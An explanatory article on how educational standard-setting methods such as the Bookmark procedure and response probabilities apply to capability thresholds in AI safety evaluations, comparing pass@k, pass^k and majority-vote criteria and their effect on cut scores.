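# Success probability thresholds for AI models under repeated sampling

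## Bookmark cut scores, AI capability triggers and repeated attempts

A success probability threshold is the chance of success at which an evaluator will say that a person or machine can do a task. Educational testers have used such thresholds for decades because exams have to turn a range of scores into verdicts such as "proficient". Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) need them too because current AI models generate their words and actions partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail the identical task on the next. Evaluators therefore have to decide how often a model must succeed before they say it can do the task.

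The decision matters most in the safety policies of AI developers. Most of these policies contain capability triggers, which are stated levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or by guarding the model's files more closely against theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has called its triggers "capability thresholds", and Google has called its own "critical capability levels".

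Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities with which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm along some foreseeable path, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results with an alert threshold, which the company sets so that it has notice before a model reaches the critical level. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer analysis and a response plan. If it reaches the critical level, the company also draws on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

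A definition of this kind does not specify a success rate. Suppose a model tries to break into a practice computer network during an evaluation and succeeds on three attempts out of ten. A criminal who can easily retry might consider the model a working tool, while a company that wanted to automate its own security testing would probably consider it unreliable. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the developer puts into assessing the risk, which is a reason to test conservatively. It also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

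### The Bookmark method

In education, turning a described level of competence into a number is called standard setting. Specialists distinguish the performance standard, a description in words of the competence someone should have, from the cut score, the point on an ability scale that divides "below the level" from "at the level". Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, stress that there is no existing boundary between the two groups for a panel to discover. The panel translates a policy decision into a location on a scale, which involves value judgements. A capability trigger is a performance standard in this sense, and a developer who wants to test for it needs something like a cut score.

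In the Angoff method, which is older and still common, panelists estimate the share of barely qualified examinees who would answer each question correctly. This is tedious, and panelists tend to overestimate the share for hard questions and underestimate it for easy ones. Daniel Lewis, Howard Mitzel and Donald Green developed the Bookmark method in 1996 as a simpler alternative. Within seven years, 31 US states had used it on large-scale tests, according to *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006).

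In the bookmark procedure, the testing agency first estimates the difficulty of each question from real examinees' answers. It then prints a booklet with one question per page, ordered from easiest to hardest. A question worth several points appears once for each score an examinee could earn on it.

The agency then convenes a panel, usually of teachers or other people who know the subject and the examinees. Lin recommends 24 panelists and a minimum of 18, split into small groups. Each panelist reads the description of the level, such as "basic literacy", and pictures a borderline examinee, one who only just meets it. The panelist then goes through the questions in order from page one and places the bookmark at the first one that this examinee would not be likely to answer correctly.

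"Likely" needs a number, which testers call the response probability (RP). The method's designers suggest 67%, or RP67. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes how a committee used the method to set literacy levels for American adults. The committee put the number in everyday terms by asking its panelists whether a person with the skills in question would answer correctly two out of three times.

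Panelists place their bookmarks three times. They first judge individually, then discuss their placements within their group and judge again. Before the last round, they usually see what share of real test takers would land in each category, which helps them check whether their placements are realistic. They don't have to agree, and the median placement is commonly used. The cut score is the ability at which an examinee would have a 67% chance of correctly answering the last question before the bookmark.

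Cizek and colleagues work through an example using a British reading test for 11-year-olds, with twelve panelists and a fifty-page booklet. Seven panelists chose the question on page 6 as the boundary of the lowest level, three chose page 5 and two chose page 2. The analysts looked up the ability that gives a 67% chance of success on each panelist's chosen question, then took the mean of the twelve values instead of the median. They print the result as −1.594 on a scale where zero is average (the mean of the twelve values in their table is about −1.65) and convert it to a raw score of 15.25 out of 50. The raw score is higher than 6, even though no bookmark went past page 6, because a child at the cut score also has some chance of answering each of the harder questions that follow correctly, and those chances add up to several more points.

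### The success curve and the logit

Looking up "the ability that gives a 67% chance" presupposes a curve that links ability to success. The simplest one in wide use comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, who wrote the odds of a correct answer as a product of two numbers, the person's ability and the question's easiness. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p); Rasch compared them to betting odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference:

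ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the logit of p. De Boeck uses the same form, with ability and difficulty both measured in logits. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve. It is near zero when a person's ability is far below the question's difficulty, passes through 50% when the two are equal, and levels off just under 100% when ability is far above difficulty.

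Under the Bookmark method's RP67 criterion, an examinee counts as having mastered a question only if they have at least a 67% chance of answering it correctly. A 67% chance means odds of 0.67 to 0.33, or about two to one, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 0.708. On the curve, the examinee's ability must therefore be at least 0.708 logits above the question's difficulty.

The usual defence of two thirds is a statistical result by the psychometrician Huynh Huynh. As Lin explains, he found that for questions nobody can get right by guessing, a correct answer carries the most information about ability when the success probability is exactly 2/3. Other specialists prefer 50% for Rasch's model because the ability needed to reach it equals the question's difficulty. The two-thirds figure is a reasoned convention, and choosing a different one can move the cut score.

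### Repeating a task with a person and with a model

Testers use these methods partly because they cannot measure p for a person directly. Rasch noted that in perception experiments, a researcher can show a subject the same faint stimulus many times and count the responses. But repeating an intelligence test even once tends to improve the results, and after a few more repetitions the subject would recognise the questions. Rasch considered direct estimation a remote prospect, so he modelled p using the person's ability and the question's easiness. He admitted that this split might look bold or even artificial, but it allowed him to use answers to many different questions in place of many answers to one.

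*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) makes the same point more generally. People learn, get tired and become familiar with the procedure, so their second answer depends on their first. A standard text on test theory, by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, avoids this problem with a thought experiment in which someone asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brains and asks again, many times over. The proportion of favourable answers is his probability of giving one. Nobody can run this experiment, but much of test theory relies on it to define what a probability of success means for one person.

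Erasing an AI model's memory between attempts is routine. The evaluator opens a new session that holds nothing from the last one, restores the test computer or database to its starting state, and runs the task again. The model's weights, which were set in training, stay the same, so it neither learns nor tires between runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore treat the success probability of a task as a fixed, unknown quantity and estimate it as C/N, where C is the number of successes in N runs. This probability is the single-attempt success rate, p, which AI researchers also call pass@1.

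If evaluators estimate a model's success probability p on a task by counting successes in N attempts, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. For a true p of 0.7, that is about 14 percentage points after ten attempts and still nearly 5 after a hundred. Many evaluators have run each task only once and relied on the number of tasks to average out the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested this approach in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 runs on a software repair benchmark. The same system's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Much of the variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

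The rate also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers varied only the computing resources available during a test of command-line work, and results differed by 6 points between the most and least generous configurations. A value of p therefore holds for a stated model, set of tools and budget. It also assumes that each try starts fresh. If the model starts its next try with notes on why the last one failed, its chances have changed, and the two tries are no longer independent.

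### Four ways to summarise the attempts

An evaluator can turn several independent attempts at a task into a verdict in more than one way. The table uses the example of a model that makes three attempts at one task, with a 70% chance of success on each.

| Criterion | What counts as success | Formula | p = 0.7, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (p, pass@1) | One attempt succeeds | p | 70% |
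| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 97.3% |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | p^k | 34.3% |
| Majority vote (consensus@k) | The most common of k answers is correct | p³ + 3p²(1 − p) for k = 3 | 78.4% |

The arithmetic is short. All three attempts fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which leaves 97.3% for at least one success. All three succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. A majority vote comes out right if two or three attempts are right, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441; adding 0.343 gives 78.4%. (If the two wrong attempts give different answers, a single correct one ties with them, and the evaluator needs a rule for ties. The table counts that case as a failure.)

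Each criterion fits a different use. Programmers adopted pass@k because they can easily recognise a success by running candidate programs against a set of tests and keeping one that passes. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, where an agent needs to handle the same request properly every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect consistency. Majority voting suits questions with a short answer that a program can compare across attempts, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. METR's time horizons instead measure the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed 50% or 80% of the time.

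Evaluators have to estimate these quantities from counts, and putting the observed rate into the formula introduces a bias. *τ-bench* instead uses every possible group of k attempts from those made. With seven successes in ten attempts, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29.2%, compared with 34.3% from cubing 0.7. Only one group contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 99.2%.

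A Bookmark panel never had to choose among such criteria, because an examinee answers each question once, but its 67% could still be read in two ways. *Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* illustrates both with a man called John, who has a 70% chance of answering a test question correctly. The figure may mean that John would succeed in 70% of repeated attempts if his memory of each attempt were erased before the next. Or it may mean that 70% of people with John's ability always answer the question correctly and the other 30% never do. Ordinary test data cannot show which reading is true of John.

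A model that scores 67% on a set of equally difficult tasks may solve each task about two times in three, or it may solve two thirds of them every time and the rest never. A few dozen runs per task will usually show which. Choosing what to count as a success is harder. Suppose experts have a list of cyberattack tasks in order of difficulty and are looking for the last one that a borderline dangerous model would master. If they define mastery as a 67% success rate, they need to specify whether that rate applies to single attempts, to batches of three with at least one success, to batches of three without a failure, or to answers chosen by vote.

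## What happened when bookmark panels used 67% or 80%

A bookmark is a page number, and the testing agency needs the response probability (RP) to turn it into a point on the ability scale. Rasch's curve, in which the logit of success equals ability minus difficulty, assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. Many tests use a more flexible version, which gives each task a second number, its steepness a:

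ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × (ability − b)

Here b is the task's difficulty. When a is large, a small gain in ability takes an examinee from usually failing the task to usually passing it. To find the cut score, analysts replace p with the RP, take b and a from the last task before the bookmark, and solve for ability:

cut = b + ln(RP/(1 − RP))/a

The last term is the amount that the RP adds to the difficulty of the marked task.

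| Steepness a | Added at RP50 | Added at RP67 | Added at RP80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.42 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

With a = 1, moving from RP67 to RP80 on the same task raises the cut by 0.68 logits. On any task with a = 1, a person at the higher cut has about twice the odds of success of a person at the lower cut, for example a 66% chance instead of 50%.

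The RP can also change the order of the tasks. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and steepness 2, and task B has difficulty −0.3 and steepness 0.5. At RP50, B is easier. At RP80, an examinee needs an ability of 0.69 for A and 2.47 for B, so B comes later in the booklet. Agencies that use curves that differ in steepness therefore need a separate booklet for each RP.

### Why the bookmark should move

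The borderline examinee panelists picture has the same ability whichever RP the agency chooses, so changing the RP should move the bookmark but not the cut score.

For example, a booklet might have thirty tasks with difficulties from 0.1 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1, all with a steepness of 1. If a panel has in mind a borderline examinee with an ability of 2.0, the last task this person masters is number 20 at RP50, number 12 at RP67 (task 13 would require an ability of 2.01) and number 6 at RP80. The three cut scores are 2.0, 1.91 and 1.99, and they differ slightly only because the tasks are 0.1 apart. If the panel ignored the instruction and left its bookmark after task 12 at RP80, the cut score would be 2.59.

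This lets researchers check panels even though no "correct" cut score exists. They can give similar groups of experts different RPs and see whether the groups arrive at the same cut score.

Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020), in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, randomly assigned content experts to use a response probability of 67% (RP67) or 80% (RP80). If the experts had judged consistently, the two groups would have set very similar cut scores, but their cut scores differed substantially. The researchers concluded that this calls into question whether content experts can make the judgements the bookmark method requires.

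### The adult literacy panels

An earlier experiment shows how such differences arise. In July 2004, before it set literacy levels for American adults, the National Research Council committee tried out three RPs with 42 panelists from adult education. The panelists worked with three booklets of tasks from a 1992 national survey: 39 prose tasks (using texts such as newspaper articles), 71 document tasks (using forms, bus schedules and the like) and 42 quantitative tasks (such as working out a tip).

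The organisers sorted the panelists by professional background and then randomly assigned them to nine tables, so that each table had a mix of teachers, managers and researchers. Three tables used RP50, three used RP67 and three used RP80, with training and booklets for their level. Each table set three cut scores (basic, intermediate and advanced) in two of the three areas. The organisers asked panelists not to discuss their instructions with other tables. Richard Patz, one of the Bookmark method's developers, led the session.

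Eight to ten panelists judged each area at each RP. The table below gives their median results for RP67 and RP80 and the share of American adults who would fall below each cut.

| Area and level | Bookmark: RP67 / RP80 | Cut score: RP67 / RP80 | Adults below: RP67 / RP80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, basic | 6 / 6 | 211 / 226 | 15.5% / 20.6% |
| Prose, intermediate | 20 / 20 | 270 / 289 | 43.6% / 56.2% |
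| Prose, advanced | 33 / 32 | 336 / 362 | 84.5% / 93.9% |
| Document, basic | 12.5 / 13 | 189 / 213 | 12.0% / 18.2% |
| Document, intermediate | 51 / 43.5 | 255 / 263.5 | 38.0% / 43.6% |
| Document, advanced | 70.5 / 64 | 343.5 / 330 | 89.8% / 83.9% |
| Quantitative, basic | 10.5 / 14 | 244 / 283 | 29.2% / 51.7% |
| Quantitative, intermediate | 25 / 30 | 307 / 349 | 67.6% / 88.9% |
| Quantitative, advanced | 38 / 39 | 351.5 / 389 | 90.0% / 97.8% |

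Only three of the nine RP80 bookmarks came earlier than their RP67 counterparts, though all nine should have. Two were in the same place and four were later, including all three in the quantitative area, where the RP80 panelists required more tasks and a higher success rate on each. As a result, eight of the nine cut scores were higher at RP80. At the basic quantitative level, the share of adults below the cut rose from 29% to 52%. For intermediate document literacy, by contrast, the RP80 panelists placed their bookmarks seven or eight tasks earlier, and the cut rose by only 8.5 points.

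Some of this is probably noise, because the groups were small. Two tables of five panelists worked on the quantitative tasks at RP67 with identical instructions, and their median cuts for the basic level were 216 and 271. That 55-point gap is larger than the 39-point gap between the RP67 and RP80 groups, so no single row of the results table is strong evidence about the RP.

The pooled analysis is more convincing. In an appendix, the National Research Council committee combined all 252 judgements from the first round, which panelists made before discussing their placements. Going from RP50 to RP80 moved the bookmark about two tasks earlier on average. This shift was in the right direction but only borderline significant. The change to RP80 also raised the cut score by about 40 points, a highly significant effect.

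*The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* (Kolstad, 2018) provides a rough estimate of how far the cut would have risen if nobody had moved a bookmark. It puts the increase from RP50 to RP65 at 17 to 20 points on the survey's document scale. RP80 is 2.24 times as far from RP50 in logits as RP65 is, so the increase from RP50 to RP80 would be about 38 to 45 points. The observed increase of 40 points, an average over all three areas, falls inside that range, so the panelists seem to have made very little of the adjustment they needed to make.

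In a questionnaire afterwards, the committee asked panelists which way they would have moved their bookmarks under a different RP, and 27 of 37 gave answers that reflected a correct understanding. Knowing how far to move a bookmark is much harder, because a panelist needs to know how quickly a borderline examinee's chances fall from one page to the next, and few people can judge that well.

### A harder booklet

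A companion experiment varied the tasks rather than the RP. In *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) gave content experts booklets of differing difficulty. A harder booklet shouldn't change the cut score, because a consistent panelist would stop at an earlier page. The cut scores again differed substantially and systematically.

Panelists may be guided partly by position, which would explain both sets of results. Someone who feels that a basic reader should get through roughly the first sixth of a booklet will stop near the same page whether the RP is 67% or 80%, and whether the tasks are easy or hard. The formula then converts that page into quite different abilities.

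This would be a problem for anyone who built such a booklet for AI models. A set of cyberattack tasks has no natural range of difficulty, because its makers choose how many easy and hard tasks to include, often according to what they can build and score. If experts' bookmarks depend on that mix, the makers would influence the cut score without intending to.

### The case for 67%

The literacy committee hoped its experiment would help it choose an RP, but it found no evidence that one value was better than another. Panelists did complain that it was hard to place a bookmark under RP50 because they had to think about an even chance. The committee settled on 67% because the method's developers recommend it and most panels use it. It considered 80% more suitable when an examiner has to be very sure that someone has mastered a skill, as in a licensing exam.

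The committee also decided that its findings didn't discredit the method, because it had chosen the panelists carefully and given them clear instructions, and because people are known to find probabilities difficult. It quoted the developers' view that a cut score can be valid even if panelists misunderstand the RP, just as people can validly interpret a test score without knowing item response theory (the family of models behind these curves). The comparison isn't very persuasive, because a panelist is supposed to apply the RP on every page, while a parent can use a child's test score without knowing the theory.

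Checks that involve no panel give better support. Feseker, Gnambs and Artelt (2021), in *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency*, compared bookmark cut scores from a large German study with those from a statistical model that sorts test takers by their patterns of answers. The two methods' average cut scores were quite similar in a sample of 13,897 ninth-graders and in one sample of adults, but further apart in a second adult sample. That a bookmark panel's cut score can be close to an independent estimate is some evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't single out 67% as the right RP.

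The technical argument for two thirds comes from Huynh. Under Rasch's model, a task provides p(1 − p) information about ability. Huynh split this into a part from correct answers and a part from incorrect ones. The correct part is p × p(1 − p), or p²(1 − p), which is greatest when p = 2/3. The incorrect part is greatest at 1/3, and the sum of the two is greatest at 1/2. Kolstad points out that someone who wants all the information in the answers should choose a value closer to 50%.

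The peak at two thirds is also fairly flat. The correct-answer part is 0.148 at p = 2/3, 0.128 at 80% and 0.125 at 50%, so either alternative keeps about 85% of the maximum. It is unclear why a panel should care about this quantity. It measures how much a correct answer helps to estimate someone's ability, while the panel is trying to decide how much ability is enough.

*Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* disputes this defence. It begins by noting that advocates of the method have responded to the experiments by recommending 67%, partly because of the information argument. If every panel used 67%, their cut scores would no longer differ because of the RP. But panelists who barely respond to the number would still barely respond to it, and the agency would have no second group using a different RP to reveal this.

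The convention developed mostly for practical reasons. Kolstad traces the 80% figure to a 1982 article that called it the "mastery threshold". The Educational Testing Service then adopted it for a national reading assessment. When it tried 80% on a mathematics assessment in 1986, too few questions qualified for the top level, so staff used 65%, the midpoint between 50% and 80%. The board that oversees the national assessments later found that 65% left it with few examples for its advanced level, and it lowered the figure to 50%. Many states chose two thirds because it is easy to explain to panels. Kolstad concludes that no theory settles how high the number should be.

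He wants agencies to consider which mistake is worse. With a high RP, fewer people pass the cut but fail the task, while more people miss the cut even though they can often do the task. In the 1992 survey, 72% of adults correctly answered a question about an appliance repair, but only 52% had a score high enough for an 80% chance of doing so. A *New York Times* reporter took such scores to mean that about half of adults could not answer anything harder than examples like this.

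The same misreading would be more serious with a capability trigger. If the experts don't move their bookmark, raising the RP from 67% to 80% raises the cut, so a model has to be more capable before the developer must act. A model that succeeded at the marked cyberattack seven times in ten would fall below the RP80 cut, even though that success rate would still worry most defenders. A developer who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm has a reason to choose a low RP, but that reason doesn't come from the educational convention.

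### Many examinees once, or one examinee many times

Even an agreed figure of 67% can be read in the same two ways as John's 70% chance of answering a test question. In 1990, the statistician Paul Holland contrasted the "random sampling" reading, which is the share of equally able examinees who succeed, with the "stochastic subject" reading, which is one examinee's chance of success over imagined repetitions. Kolstad uses the first reading when he explains mastery in terms of a substantial majority of the people with a given score. The literacy committee's phrase "two out of three times" fits the second, because it describes one individual.

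The cut score formula is the same whether 67% is the share of borderline examinees who know the answer or each examinee's chance of answering correctly. The expected results differ only when examinees get another try. For example, 67 of 100 borderline examinees might answer a question correctly. A second try changes nothing if those 67 always know the answer and the other 33 never do, but if each examinee has a 67% chance on every try, about 22 of the 33 who failed will succeed on the second.

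Educational testers can observe what share of equally able people succeed, since thousands of people take the same test, but they can't observe how often one person would succeed over repeated attempts.

With an AI model, by contrast, the chance that one model succeeds on a task is much easier to estimate than the share of equally able models that would succeed. Resetting the model between attempts carries out Lord and Novick's thought experiment, so its share of successes estimates its chance on that task. A developer testing its most capable model, however, may have no others like it to test. The single model's chance is also more useful for a capability trigger, because the developer has to decide about that model and attackers can rerun it.

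Even a hundred attempts may not be enough to tell whether a model has reached a given RP. If it succeeds in 71 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 80%, so an evaluator couldn't say with confidence that it had passed RP67 or failed RP80. Narrowing that range to 5 points either way takes about 320 attempts, which requires little compute for a short question but a lot for a task that takes a model hours.

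### What would be left for a panel of experts

The literacy panelists were bad at estimating success rates, but evaluators can measure a model's success rate directly if they can run it on each task a few hundred times. Experts would still have to decide which tasks matter and what success rate would make a model dangerous, since repeated runs can't determine either.

They might also want an ability scale, so that they can use results on one set of tasks to learn about performance on others. AI researchers increasingly fit the kind of curve that testers use, often so they can run fewer questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, warns that ability in such a statistical model is a hidden quantity defined by the model's equations, not the share of questions answered correctly. Readers who confuse the two can misinterpret the results. The paper's general form of the model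 also allows for several abilities. If one AI model is better at finding software flaws and another at moving through a network, they may find the same tasks difficult in a different order. A bookmark needs a single order, so the experts would have to check that one exists before they marked a page.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a looser procedure for AI evaluators than the Bookmark method. It allows a capability threshold to be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or a comparison such as high-school-level performance. Experts should agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, so that they don't debate it after seeing the results. In the paper's running example, a model would cross the threshold if it could write malicious code and move through a network while evading standard security products "with high probability". The experts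 would still need to decide what probability counts as high.

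## Converting one success criterion into another

A phrase such as "with high probability" needs to specify a success rate and the number of attempts the model gets. A 67% chance of at least one success in ten attempts is a much weaker requirement than a 67% chance of success on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, an evaluator can compare such requirements by converting each into a minimum single-attempt success rate, p. These conversions apply to one task at a time. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, putting an average over unlike tasks into the formulas generally gives a different answer.

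### From a batch of attempts back to one

Let q be the probability that the evaluator requires, such as 67%. All k attempts at a task fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If pass@k has to reach q, this probability can be no higher than 1 − q. At the boundary:

(1 − p)^k = 1 − q, so p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k)

To have a 67% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (q = 67%), the model needs to succeed on only 10.5% of single attempts, because the tenth root of 0.33 is 0.895 and 1 − 0.895 = 0.105.

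If pass^k has to reach q, the calculation is shorter:

p^k = q, so p = q^(1/k)

A model needs to succeed on 96.1% of attempts to have a 67% chance of ten successes in a row, because the tenth root of 0.67 is 0.961.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe pass@k as a measure of capability and pass^k as a measure of reliability. On a single task with k fixed, however, both depend only on the model's success probability p and rise with it. Switching between them therefore doesn't change which model ranks higher on the task, but it does change how high p must be for a model to count as having mastered it.

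### Why a majority vote turns on 50%

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong and k is odd, so there are no ties. The vote is right if at least (k + 1)/2 of the answers are right. The chance of exactly j right answers is C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k answers. Adding this up from j = (k + 1)/2 to j = k gives the chance that the vote is right. There is no short formula for finding p from that chance, but a computer can find it easily.

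For three attempts, subtracting p from the formula p³ + 3p²(1 − p) shows how much the vote adds to a single attempt:

gain from voting = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Voting among answers that are each right with probability p raises accuracy when p is above 50%, lowers it when p is below 50%, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 50%.

The same holds for any odd number of attempts. Every sequence of right and wrong answers has a mirror image, in which each right answer becomes wrong and each wrong one becomes right. Exactly one of the two has a majority of right answers. If p is 50%, they are equally likely, so the vote is right half the time. More generally, if the majority is d answers larger than the minority, the sequence with the right majority is (p/(1 − p))^d times as likely as its mirror image. Since d is at least 1, voting strengthens whichever tendency the single answers already have. *Odds Law*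 (Aksu, 2026) identifies the 50% threshold with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a large jury tends towards the truth if its members are better than chance and towards error if they are worse.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could judge whether AI coding agents had met particular requirements. On about a fifth of the requirements, the model was wrong more often than right. Its single verdicts on these were correct 10.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% for majorities of three and 2.4% for majorities of seven. Majorities of nine could not be correct, because the researchers had used the same nine verdicts to select these requirements. The effect on the model's overall score is more informative, with three votes raising it by 0.6 points and nine lowering it by 3.6.

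### The conversion table

The table gives the single-attempt success rate that a model needs under each rule. The last column shows how far each rule moves the cut score at 67%, compared with a single attempt. It assumes that the bookmark stays where it is and that the marked task has a steepness of 1.

| Rule | p needed for q = 50% | p needed for q = 67% | p needed for q = 80% | Change in cut at 67% (logits) |
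|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@100 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% | −5.20 |
| pass@10 | 6.7% | 10.5% | 14.9% | −2.85 |
| pass@5 | 12.9% | 19.9% | 27.5% | −2.10 |
| pass@3 | 20.6% | 30.9% | 41.5% | −1.51 |
| Majority of nine | 50% | 57.1% | 63.4% | −0.42 |
| Majority of five | 50% | 59.3% | 67.3% | −0.33 |
| Majority of three | 50% | 61.5% | 71.3% | −0.24 |
| One attempt | 50% | 67% | 80% | 0 |
| pass^3 | 79.4% | 87.5% | 92.8% | +1.24 |
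| pass^5 | 87.1% | 92.3% | 95.6% | +1.78 |
| pass^10 | 93.3% | 96.1% | 97.8% | +2.49 |

Majority voting lowers the required success rate the least. Even with nine votes, a model must be right on 57% of single attempts for the majority answer to be right 67% of the time, because no number of votes can help a model that is right less than half the time.

### Attempts against response probability

Suppose a panel marks a cyberattack task at RP67 with single attempts in mind. If the organisers keep the bookmark and the 67% but score the model by pass@10, the cut falls by 2.85 logits, about four times the 0.68 logits that raising the RP to 80% would add. The odds that a model at the cut completes the marked task in a single attempt fall to about a seventeenth of their original value. The capability trigger would therefore apply to much weaker models.

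A consistent panel would compensate by placing its bookmark later. But the adult literacy panels barely adjusted to a change in response probability, and it seems unlikely that experts would do better when the adjustment needed is four times as large. The risk of adjusting too little is greater if the experts mark the task first and engineers choose the number of attempts afterwards.

One retry more than offsets raising the required success rate from 67% to 80%. A model with two attempts needs a p of 55% to reach 80%, while a model with one attempt needs a p of 67% to meet RP67. Once k is large, doubling it roughly halves the p that pass@k requires and lowers the cut by about 0.69 logits (the natural logarithm of 2), which is about the same size as the step between RP67 and RP80. On steeper tasks both effects shrink by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change.

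As k grows without limit, the required p approaches zero, whatever percentage the evaluator chose. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this limit to define a model's "capability boundary" as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts, however low its probability of success on a single attempt. They approximate unlimited attempts with 64.

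Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) that evaluators should rarely use pass@k. He calls it "exponentially forgiving" because a fairly low k can make almost any system look good. A system that works 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He makes an exception where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is involved in each attempt. His objection applies less to attackers, who can retry automatically, but the choice of k still needs a justification. For a capability trigger, the natural justification is an estimate of how many attempts a real attacker could make.

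### A booklet of six tasks

The table shows a model's chance of meeting each success criterion for a hypothetical set of six tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest. Evaluators know the model's single-attempt success rate on each task.

| Task | One attempt (p) | pass@10 | Majority of five | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 85% | over 99.9% | 97.3% | 19.7% |
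| 3 | 70% | over 99.9% | 83.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 40% | 99.4% | 31.7% | about 0.01% |
| 5 | 12% | 72.1% | 1.4% | near 0 |
| 6 | 2% | 18.3% | under 0.1% | near 0 |

If mastery means a success rate of at least 67%, the model has mastered tasks 1 to 3 both on single attempts and under a majority of five. It has mastered tasks 1 to 5 under pass@10, but only task 1 under pass^10. If the experts had defined a dangerous model as one that masters task 4, this model would count as dangerous only under pass@10.

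Raising the requirement from 67% to 80% removes at most one task under each rule. The model loses task 3 on single attempts and task 5 under pass@10, while its results under majority voting and pass^10 stay the same. Changing the rule makes more difference, since the total at 67% ranges from one to five tasks depending on the rule.

An evaluator who ran Task 6 twenty times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no successes, even though the model's pass@100 would be 87%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that seeing no successes doesn't establish that p is zero.

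The formulas also give the number of consecutive failures an evaluator would need to see to rule out mastery. A model falls short of mastery under pass@10 at 67% if p is below 10.5%. A model with a rate of exactly 10.5% would fail 28 times in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 28 straight failures are reasonable evidence that the true rate is lower. For pass@100, the number is about 270. In general, ruling out mastery takes about 2.7 times as many failed runs as the number of attempts the rule allows, which could be expensive if each run lasts several hours.

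### Recognising a success

Pass@k measures the chance that a batch contains a success, but someone who wants to use that success has to find it among the failures. This is easy if a program can check every attempt without error. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of proof checkers in mathematics, which accept only valid proofs. Most checkers are less reliable. Software tests, for instance, may pass a program with a bug they don't cover.

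Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when a user makes k attempts and picks at random among those the checker accepts:

chance of a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Let s be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and a the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted. The chance that repeated sampling returns a right answer is then a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. More attempts bring the chance of an acceptance closer to 100% but don't change a/s, so the chance of returning a right answer can never exceed a/s.

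On task 5, where p is 12%, suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Then a is 0.12 and s is 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88, or 0.208. After ten attempts, the user has a 52% chance of picking a right answer, compared with a pass@10 of 72%. Even unlimited attempts would raise that chance only to 58%, so the model would no longer master task 5 at the 67% threshold.

Logits make it easy to see how good the checker must be. Aksu shows that acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. In this example the ratio is 10, which adds 2.30 logits and raises the model on task 5 from −1.99 to 0.31, or 58%. Reaching 67% would require a ratio of about 15, so the checker could accept no more than one in fifteen wrong answers.

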